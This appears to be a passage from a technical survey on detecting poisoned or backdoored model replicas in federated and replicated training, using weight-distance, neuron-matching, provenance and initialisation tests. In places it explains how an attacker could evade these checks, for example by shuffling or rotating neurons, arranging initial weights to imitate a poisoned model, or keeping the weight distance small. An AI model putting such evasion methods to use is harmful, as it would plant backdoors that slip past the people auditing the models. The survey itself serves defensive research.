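All these tests depend on neuron order. Suppose a participant fine-tunes $\theta_1$ and then shuffles the neurons of the result. The shuffled model is no more likely to be close to $\theta_1$ than to a random reordering of $\theta_1$, so the permutation test treats the two models as independent. In the faster test, the best matching is the shuffle, which looks random.

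Zhu and colleagues' robust test uses the fact that each neuron has two sets of incoming weights. It works as follows:

1. Run the same text through both models and record the two totals, $Gx$ and $Ux$, for each neuron.
2. Match the neurons by their gate totals, then match them again by their up totals.
3. Use Spearman's correlation to measure how well the two matchings agree with each other, not with the original order.

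Shuffling a block moves each neuron's gate and up weights together. This changes the gate matching and the up matching in the same way, so they still agree if the models are related. Independent models should give two unrelated matchings, but no theorem guarantees this. For example, training might create similar links between gate and up weights in separate models, making the matchings agree more often than they would by chance. The test therefore doesn't give exact p-values. In practice, its values for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, while those for the dependent pairs were all below 10⁻³⁰⁷.

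The robust test also worked on disguised models. Zhu and colleagues rotated and rescaled the weights of Llama 2 7B without changing its outputs, then compared the result with the original. The two order-based matching tests gave values of 0.52 and 0.32, while the robust test again gave a value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. They had also tried to undo such rotations by finding the rotation that best aligned the two models, but this didn't work as a test because they could align independent models in the same way.

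In a harder experiment, they replaced one feed-forward block at a time in Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Each new block was twice as wide, started from random weights and learned to imitate the block it replaced. The robust test gave values below 10⁻¹⁷³ for 31 of the 32 blocks and about 10⁻²⁶ for the other, which had learned its task poorly. The robust test can therefore link a block to one that it learned to imitate, even if the two did not share initial weights.

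For networks without gates, such as GPT-2, Zhu and colleagues train a gated block to imitate the original block in each model, then compare the new blocks. A server would have to do the same for most ordinary image classifiers, but nobody seems to have tested how well the method works on them.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares models without matching their neurons. It multiplies the two weight matrices of a residual block to get $M = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$. Reordering or rescaling the hidden neurons doesn't change this product, because the changes to the two matrices cancel. Training tends to give $M$ a component along the identity matrix even in unrelated models, so the method subtracts that component before measuring cosine similarity. This reduced the similarity between independent small GPT-2 models from 0.027 to 0.0015. The method separated all 21 related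 pairs of these models from all 24 unrelated pairs, including three in which one model had learned to imitate the other's outputs. An attacker could probably still disguise a copy by rotating the residual stream by $R$, which turns $M$ into $R^\top MR$.

### Common origin does not mean harmless

An honest fine-tuned model and a poisoned one both depend on the model they started from. The table below shows what a server should expect in five cases when it compares a replica with an honest one that started from the global model. These expectations are inferences from the work of Zhu and colleagues, the reference distances in *Proof-of-Learning* and the matching experiments by Ito and colleagues. No study has made all these measurements on the same replicas.

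| Replica | Raw distance | Aligned distance | Order-based tests | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start, honest | Small after short training | Small | Dependent | Dependent |
| Shared start, poisoned | Often small, larger for crude attacks | About the same as the raw distance | Dependent | Dependent |
| Reordered copy of a shared-start replica | Up to about 1.4 times the weight norm | About the same as before reordering | Appears independent | Dependent |
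| Independent initialisation, honest | About 1.3 times the weight norm | About 1.2 times the weight norm | Independent | Independent |
| Independent initialisation, poisoned | About 1.3 times the weight norm | About 1.2 times the weight norm | Independent | Independent |

The first two rows apply only to short training runs, because long runs from the same weights can end up almost as far apart as unrelated models. A reordered copy may or may not be poisoned.

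The dependence tests solve part of the earlier problem with the honest newcomer, whose MAD score was far higher than the tampered replica's. A server can recognise that the newcomer has a separate origin, and compare the tampered replica only with replicas that share its starting point. If the server sent everyone the same global model, a separate origin also shows that a participant did not train from it.

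Testing each block separately could reveal a partial replacement. If an attacker replaces one block with a separately trained one and leaves the other 31 alone, the combined p-value will still be tiny, but the new block's own p-value usually won't be small. Zhu and colleagues used a similar comparison to find which parts of the language model StripedHyena came from Mistral 7B. In the first block, the attention queries had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁹, while the feed-forward gate and up weights had p-values of 0.52 and 0.72.

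None of these measurements can reliably distinguish the last two rows. The theorem behind the permutation test requires only that the second model be independent of the first. An independent model therefore has the same distribution of p-values whether it is honest or poisoned, and testing more copies would not change this. Distance does not help much either, because the distance between honest models varies by far more than the amount tampering added in the earlier VGG11 example.

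### What could separate the last two cases

The server could train its own honest models from independent initialisations. It would need a score that does not depend on the starting weights, such as one based on singular values. If a suspect replica is more abnormal than all $n$ honest models, the p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 models. The reasoning is the same as for the permutation test, but each comparison now requires a full training run.

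Thakur and Khoury set the threshold for their ancestry test this way. They warn that models with a common ancestor don't count as separate samples, so ten fine-tuned versions of one model provide little more evidence than one. The honest models must also resemble what an honest participant would have submitted, including a participant with unusual data.

Behavioural tests check for harm more directly and work for any initialisation, but the server may not know which inputs to try. The server could also train a population of models that includes poisoned ones, as the TrojAI teams did, if it can anticipate the kind of attack.

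The last possibility is to check a record of how the participant trained the model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses a developer's record, such as the order of the training data, to test whether another model is independent of that record, and gives exact p-values. Like the tests by Zhu and colleagues, this can establish where a model came from but not whether it is harmful. The records in *Proof-of-Learning* contain more detail, including the initial weights and the batches used at each step.

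### Checking the initial weights

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues check whether a claimed random start really looks random. The trainer states which distribution the weights came from, and the verifier compares this with the weights in each layer using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions,

$$D = \max_x |F_n(x) - F(x)|$$

where $F_n(x)$ is the share of the layer's weights that are at most $x$, and $F(x)$ is the share that the stated distribution predicts. If the p-value for any layer is below the chosen limit, such as 0.01, the verifier rejects the start.

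This detects training very early. A ResNet-20 failed the check after an average of seven steps and a ResNet-50 after one, when both were still barely better than guessing. A participant would therefore struggle to pass off an ordinary trained model as a new initialisation. If training began from existing weights, the participant must provide a record for those weights too. Otherwise, someone could train a poisoned model for a few more steps and claim that the poisoned weights were a lucky initialisation. In federated averaging, the server can simply check that the record begins with the global model it sent.

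The test can reject an honest start and accept a tampered one. With 20 independent layers and a significance threshold of 0.01 for each, an honest start would fail on at least one layer 18% of the time. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple tests only if the layers are not independent, but independent layers need a correction too. The test also ignores the position of each weight, so an attacker could draw the right random values and then arrange them to imitate a poisoned model, putting the largest value where that model has its largest weight, and so on. The arranged weights would be as likely to pass as any other draw. The server could prevent this by choosing the random seed itself.

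A valid start does not prove that the training data were clean. Someone who follows the procedure exactly, but trains on images with a backdoor trigger, can produce a perfectly valid record. The server would have to inspect the data as well, and even the ordinary check reveals much of it. To check the record, the verifier repeats the $Q$ largest updates in each epoch, each covering $k$ training steps. If an epoch has $S$ steps and training lasts $E$ epochs, the expected share of the data that the verifier sees is

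$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^E$$

The ResNet-20 trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps. Repeating one 12-step stretch per epoch would reveal 99.8% of its training data, which federated learning is meant to keep private.

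## How well does weight distance find poisoned replicas in experiments?

Weight distance works best when replicas start from the same weights and train briefly on the same data. Under those conditions, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues could tell honest models from backdoored ones with every distance they tried. Detection is harder when participants have different data. None of the three main studies below tested independent initialisations.

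### Krum and FLAME

Krum, which dates from 2017, is one of the earliest distance tests for federated learning. Suppose $n$ participants return updates and the server expects at most $f$ attackers. The server scores each update by its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, $N_i$:

$$K(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

It then keeps the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead.

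For example, suppose five participants return the single numbers 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5.0, and the server is configured for one attacker. Each number's score is the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours, so the scores are 0.05, 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 28.1. Krum would choose 1.1 or 1.2, which tie for the lowest score.

Because the score covers only near neighbours, one extreme update can't inflate the other updates' scores. The score also limits what attackers gain by returning similar updates. If $n$ is at least $2f+3$, each score covers at least $f+1$ neighbours. At most $f-1$ of a malicious update's neighbours can also be malicious, so at least two honest updates count towards its score.

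FLAME, from 2022, groups participants by cosine distance, then shrinks large updates and adds random noise to weaken any backdoor that gets through. This somewhat reduces accuracy on clean data, as Liu and Papadimitratos note in *FedTrident* (2026).

Both methods assume that the replicas share an initialisation, and neither matches neurons between replicas. Krum would therefore give its worst score to an honest replica if it alone had an independent initialisation.

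### Replicated training on sixteen servers

Jia, Wyllie and colleagues studied a client that pays cloud companies to train a model and wants to know whether any of them inserted a backdoor. This is an easier problem than federated learning, because every server receives the same data as well as the same starting weights. Honest replicas differ only through random batches, random changes to the training images and hardware noise. The test works as follows:

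1. The client divides training into short runs. One company, the primary server, trains the whole model and returns the weights after each run.
2. For some runs, the client sends the same starting weights to the other servers and has them repeat the work.
3. The client measures the distance between every pair of returned models. Eight honest and eight malicious servers give 120 distances, of which 28 are between honest models, 64 are between an honest and a poisoned model, and 28 are between poisoned models.
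4. It sorts the distances and finds the 28 consecutive values with the smallest variance. These should be the honest pairs, because honest servers all did the same job while each attacker planted a different backdoor.
5. To judge a server, it takes the seven of that server's 15 distances that lie closest to this cluster, since an honest server should have seven honest partners. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then checks whether the seven distances and the cluster could come from the same distribution. If the p-value is below 0.01, the client flags the server.

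The client doesn't need to know which servers are honest, but it does need a minimum for how many are.

The main experiments used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a VGG-11 on traffic signs. The runs usually began halfway through training and lasted about five epochs, or 2,000 steps for CIFAR-10. The eight backdoors ranged from a white square in the corner of the image to subtle triggers that a second neural network generated. Some backdoors worked only slightly more often than chance, because the researchers kept the poisoned models' accuracy close to normal.

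With Zest, which compares the parts of an input that models rely on, the test misclassified 1 of 240 servers across 15 experiments. It wrongly flagged an honest server with a p-value of 0.002. A limit of 0.001 would have avoided this error and still caught every malicious server, since their p-values were all below 0.001. But because that limit is picked after seeing the results, its success here is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

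These p-values aren't exact, because the test treats the two sets of distances as separate samples. When the method works as intended, an honest server's seven distances are part of the cluster of 28. This overlap makes the sets look more alike and should reduce false alarms.

In some experiments, the starting model already contained a backdoor. Honest servers still passed the test, correctly, because they had trained as instructed. But the models they returned could still contain the old backdoor, because the test evaluates only a stretch of training and not the finished model. Similarly, honest federated replicas could cluster around a poisoned global model.

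### Matching made no difference after short runs

Jia, Wyllie and colleagues also compared five distances. The honest servers used a learning rate of 0.01, which sets the size of each training step.

| Distance | Honest pairs formed a separate cluster at a rate of 0.01 | Result when poisoned models trained at lower rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance between weights | Yes | Overlap with honest pairs |
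| Cosine distance after matching with Git Re-Basin | Yes | Overlap with honest pairs |
| Cosine distance between outputs | Yes | Not reported |
| CKA, on the final layer's activations | Yes | Still separate |
| Zest | Yes | Still separate |

Matching the neurons barely changed the distances. The researchers explain that the neurons were already lined up because the replicas started from the same weights and trained only briefly. Since there was little or no reordering to undo, the experiment can't show whether matching helps when replicas are initialised independently.

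The distances overlap at lower learning rates because smaller steps usually leave a model closer to its starting weights. A poisoned model that has moved only a little can be about as close to an honest model as another honest model is. Reordering the neurons can't fix this, since they are already in the right order.

The distance also indicates little about how well a backdoor works. For one type of attack, the Zest distance from honest models stayed large even when the trigger succeeded no more often than guessing. The client can reasonably treat a large distance as evidence that a server departed from its instructions, but not as a measure of harm.

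### When the replicated test stops working

The test needed about six honest servers to reach 95% accuracy, whether there were eight servers in total or 22. Malicious servers could outnumber honest ones because each had a different backdoor, so their models did not cluster together. If attackers cooperate, the client needs an honest majority. The test still worked when five of 15 models were identical backdoored copies, but the researchers expect many errors once there are at least as many such copies as honest models.

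Small groups are difficult partly because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has too few numbers to work with. With $h$ honest servers, it compares $h-1$ distances with a cluster of $h(h-1)/2$. Even if every distance in one set is larger than every distance in the other, the p-value can't be lower than

$$\frac{2}{\binom{h(h-1)/2 + h - 1}{h-1}}$$

The smallest possible p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways to split the combined distances into two sets of the original sizes, because only two of these splits separate the distances completely. This minimum is 0.2 with three honest servers, 0.024 with four and 0.002 with five. So a test with a p-value limit of 0.01 can't flag any server when there are fewer than five honest ones. In a trial with five servers in total, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues did get a p-value of 0.2 for backdoored models.

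For small groups, they replaced the test with a MAD score, which classified every server correctly in groups of as few as five servers. But they chose the cut-off to suit their own results and warn that it might not work in other settings.

Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 made honest models vary so much that the client could no longer reliably identify their cluster. Longer runs were less of a problem, because the spread among honest models hardly changed between 400 and 4,000 steps.

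Detection was also much worse at the very start of training. When the servers all began from the same random weights, accuracy fell to 74.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that tiny differences early in training make runs diverge. Weight distance would probably be even less accurate if each server began from different random weights. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues argue that early backdoors matter less because later honest training tends to erase them, and they confirmed this for their ResNet-20.

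Repeating the work is also expensive. If an attacker needs only one poisoned step, the chance that the client checks that step is

$$\frac{mk}{T}$$

for $m$ repeated runs of $k$ steps each in a training job of $T$ steps. The researchers give an example with 45 runs, where checking five of them covers 11% of training. With 16 servers, each check adds 15 extra runs, so five checks cost 75 runs, or 1.7 times the original training job.

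### Federated detectors that compare directions and signs

*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* presents FedDAB, a defence that checks the direction of each update by averaging its cosine similarity to the other updates.

A second check uses the largest 30% of the entries in each update. The server measures how often their signs agree with the majority of participants, taking the previous three rounds into account. This can reveal a change to a small set of weights that barely affects the update's overall direction.

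FedDAB also adds a term to honest participants' training loss that pulls each replica's internal representations towards those of the global model, which makes honest updates more alike.

The main experiments had 20 participants, all of whom took part in every round. To make the data non-IID, the researchers drew each participant's share of each class from a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller $\alpha$ gives a more uneven split. The table shows how often a BadNets backdoor succeeded with six attackers and $\alpha = 1.0$. AlignIns is a direction-based detector from 2025.

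| Defence | Attack success, Fashion-MNIST (%) | Attack success, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 92.38 | 81.94 |
| Multi-Krum | 2.82 | 66.48 |
| AlignIns | 2.68 | 1.45 |
| FedDAB | 2.91 | 0.67 |

Multi-Krum matched the two newer methods on clothing images but let most of the attack through on CIFAR-100. Its Euclidean distance may have missed differences in direction that the newer methods detected, though the three methods also differ in other ways.

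These figures measure damage to the global model, not how accurately the server identified attackers. FedDAB can exclude many honest participants and still produce a good average. It removes anyone whose score is at least one standard deviation from the median on either check. If honest scores followed a normal distribution and there were no attackers, about 32% of participants would fail each check, and 53% would fail at least one if the checks were independent. The actual rate depends on how the scores are distributed, but this threshold excludes too many honest participants to justify accusing anyone of an attack.

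### Looking only at the output neurons

Liu and Papadimitratos designed FedTrident for vehicles that learn to recognise road conditions from camera images. The attackers flip labels, for example by marking roads covered in water as dry. The server looks for this in the output layer, which has one neuron per class:

1. For each output neuron $l$, it measures the change $\Delta_{k,l}$ in the incoming weights of every replica $k$. It also measures how much the $M$ participants disagree about the direction of the change, $$I_l = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_k \cos(\Delta_{k,l}, \bar\Delta_l)$$ where $\bar\Delta_l$ is their average change.
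2. It scores the neuron by $(1 + I_l)\sum_k \lVert \Delta_{k,l}\rVert$. The two neurons with the highest scores should be those for the true class and the false one.
3. It divides the participants into two clusters using only the changes to those two neurons, and discards the denser cluster.

Discarding the denser cluster reverses Krum's assumption that honest updates lie close together. Attackers who flip the same labels have a common goal, so their changes to these neurons may resemble one another more than those of honest drivers who see different roads. However, the method always makes two clusters, so in a round without attackers it would split the honest participants and discard some of them.

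FedTrident also keeps a rating for each vehicle. With the settings in the experiments, three consecutive flags are enough to exclude a new participant permanently. The server then subtracts an estimate of that participant's past contributions from the global model.

The experiments used 100 vehicles, 30 of them malicious, with $\alpha = 1.0$. The server picked 20 vehicles at random in each of 60 rounds. These are the results for two networks that classified how slippery the road was. Attack success is the share of images of water that the model labelled as dry.

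| Defence | DenseNet-121: attack success (%) | DenseNet-121: accuracy (%) | EfficientNet-B1: attack success (%) | EfficientNet-B1: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.16 | 86.18 | 3.40 | 86.08 |
| Plain averaging under attack | 41.12 | 78.93 | 32.96 | 80.48 |
| Krum | 28.04 | 66.42 | 69.32 | 64.49 |
| FLAME | 23.36 | 63.16 | 20.96 | 82.56 |
| FedTrident | 6.40 | 85.12 | 3.92 | 84.76 |

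With FedTrident, results under attack were nearly as good as those without an attack. Krum made the attack on EfficientNet-B1 twice as successful as with no defence, possibly because it keeps a single update, so if it picks a poisoned one, no honest updates dilute it. The comparison doesn't show how much of FedTrident's advantage comes from its distance test, because the ratings and the repair of the global model also contribute.

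FedDAB and FedTrident both start every round from the server's global model, so neither experiment involved independently initialised models. Both methods would have trouble with such models because their neurons would be in unrelated orders. FedDAB compares signs position by position, and about half would agree by chance. In FedTrident, the class labels fix the order of the output neurons, but each output neuron's incoming weights follow the order of the last hidden layer, so the sizes of the changes would still be comparable but not their directions.

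### False alarms from non-IID data

FedDAB tested how well separate parts of its defence coped with uneven data. The table gives the range of success rates across four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-100, with 30% of participants malicious.

| Version | Attack success, $\alpha = 1.0$ (%) | Attack success, $\alpha = 0.5$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction check only | 2.24–2.70 | 20.95–33.35 |
| Direction check and changed training | 1.77–2.15 | 12.30–21.84 |
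| Sign check only | 1.01–1.65 | 11.97–12.92 |
| Full defence | 0.67–0.73 | 0.89–1.05 |

With the more even split, the direction check was almost enough by itself, but with the less even split, roughly ten times as many attacks succeeded. Making honest updates more alike reduced the damage, as we would expect if the differences among them were part of the problem. A server can't always do this, because it requires participants to change their training.

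Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, measured false alarms more directly. They studied decentralised learning, in which participants exchange models with their neighbours instead of with a server. Each participant tries to reconstruct a backdoor trigger from every model it receives, and rejects the model if a small pattern makes it choose a particular class too often. This tests the model's behaviour, but uneven data can mislead it for a similar reason. A participant whose images are mostly cats will send a model that leans towards "cat", and a neighbour may mistake this for a backdoor that targets cats.

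Two of the 16 participants were attackers, and each participant had three neighbours. On CIFAR-10, the participants rejected 43.5% of the models they received when the data were split evenly, and 82% when they were split unevenly ($\alpha = 0.25$). An ideal defence, given the attackers' identities, would have rejected about 14%. At least two thirds of the rejected models therefore came from honest participants with even data, and more than four fifths with uneven data. The tests stopped the backdoor, but the remaining models were 13 percentage points less accurate than with the ideal defence.

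In the full method, ARGUS, the sender's other neighbours also reconstruct the trigger. A real backdoor should produce similar patterns for all of them, while false alarms depend on each neighbour's own data and usually produce unrelated patterns. This cut the rejection rate on the most uneven data from 82% to 14%. Biswas and colleagues report that, in the CIFAR-10 experiments, ARGUS wrongly rejected 1.1% of honest updates and missed 20.0% of malicious ones. A weight-distance test may not have similar error rates.

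Their experiments did include one weight-distance defence, Multi-Krum, which each participant applied to its neighbours' models. The results below are for two attackers.

| Data | Attack success with Multi-Krum (%) | Accuracy with Multi-Krum (%) | Accuracy with the ideal defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 17.8 | 41.5 | 48.4 |
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 15.1 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
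| FEMNIST, handwritten characters | 0.0 | 73.2 | 73.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.0 | 37.3 | 48.2 |

On TinyImageNet, Multi-Krum stopped the attack completely but lowered accuracy by almost 11 percentage points, probably because it discarded useful honest models along with the poisoned ones. The attackers ignored the models they received to protect their backdoor, so their weights drifted away from everyone else's. This drift may partly explain why Multi-Krum stopped the attack.

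### Why a small distance does not clear a replica

A small change in weights can have a large effect on particular inputs. Let $f(x;w)$ be the score that a network with weights $w$ gives to one class for input $x$. If an attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to the weights, then to first order

$$f(x;w+\delta) - f(x;w) \approx \nabla_w f(x;w)\cdot\delta$$

and the size of the right-hand side is at most

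$$\lVert\nabla_w f(x;w)\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

The distance test measures only $\lVert\delta\rVert$. The other factor, the length of the gradient, measures how sensitive the score is to the weights. This length depends on the input, so it can be small for ordinary images and large for images with a trigger.

For example, suppose a hidden neuron outputs 0 for ordinary images and 50 for images with a particular pattern. Raising the weight from this neuron to a class score by 0.1 raises that score by 0.1 times the neuron's output. Scores for ordinary images don't change. For images with the pattern, the class score rises by $50 \times 0.1 = 5$, which multiplies the odds of that class relative to any other by about 148. The model moves a distance of 0.1, which is 0.1% of the length of its weight vector if that vector has norm 100.

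A server can measure the gradient on its own test images, but it can't use them to measure how sensitive the network is to a trigger the server doesn't know. Matching neurons and choosing a better yardstick make $\delta$ more meaningful, but they don't help measure that sensitivity. An attacker who knows about the test can also keep the poisoned replica's weight distance within the ordinary range.

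### Most flagged participants can be honest

Even a fairly accurate test can produce as many false accusations as correct ones if attackers are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 participants are poisoned. The test detects 95% of poisoned replicas and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. On average, it flags

$$5 \times 0.95 = 4.75 \text{ poisoned replicas} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 95 \times 0.05 = 4.75 \text{ honest ones}$$

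Half of the flagged participants are honest. For 90% of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.56%.

Experiments usually include a large share of attackers, which makes each flag more likely to be correct. Half of the servers in the replicated-training study were malicious, so about 95% of flags would have been correct even with a 5% false alarm rate. The study actually had one false alarm among 120 honest servers (0.8%) and missed no attackers. With the same error rates and 5 attackers among 100 participants, about 86% of flags would be correct. However, even if we treat the servers as independent, one false alarm in 120 is also consistent with a true rate as high as 4.6%, at which only 54% of flags would be correct.

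A server could accuse a participant only after flagging them twice. If errors in different rounds were independent, the server in the first example would then accuse about 4.5 poisoned participants and 0.24 honest ones, so 95% of its accusations would be correct. But an honest participant with unusual data will probably look unusual again in the next round, so requiring two flags protects well against random noise but much less against false alarms from non-IID data.
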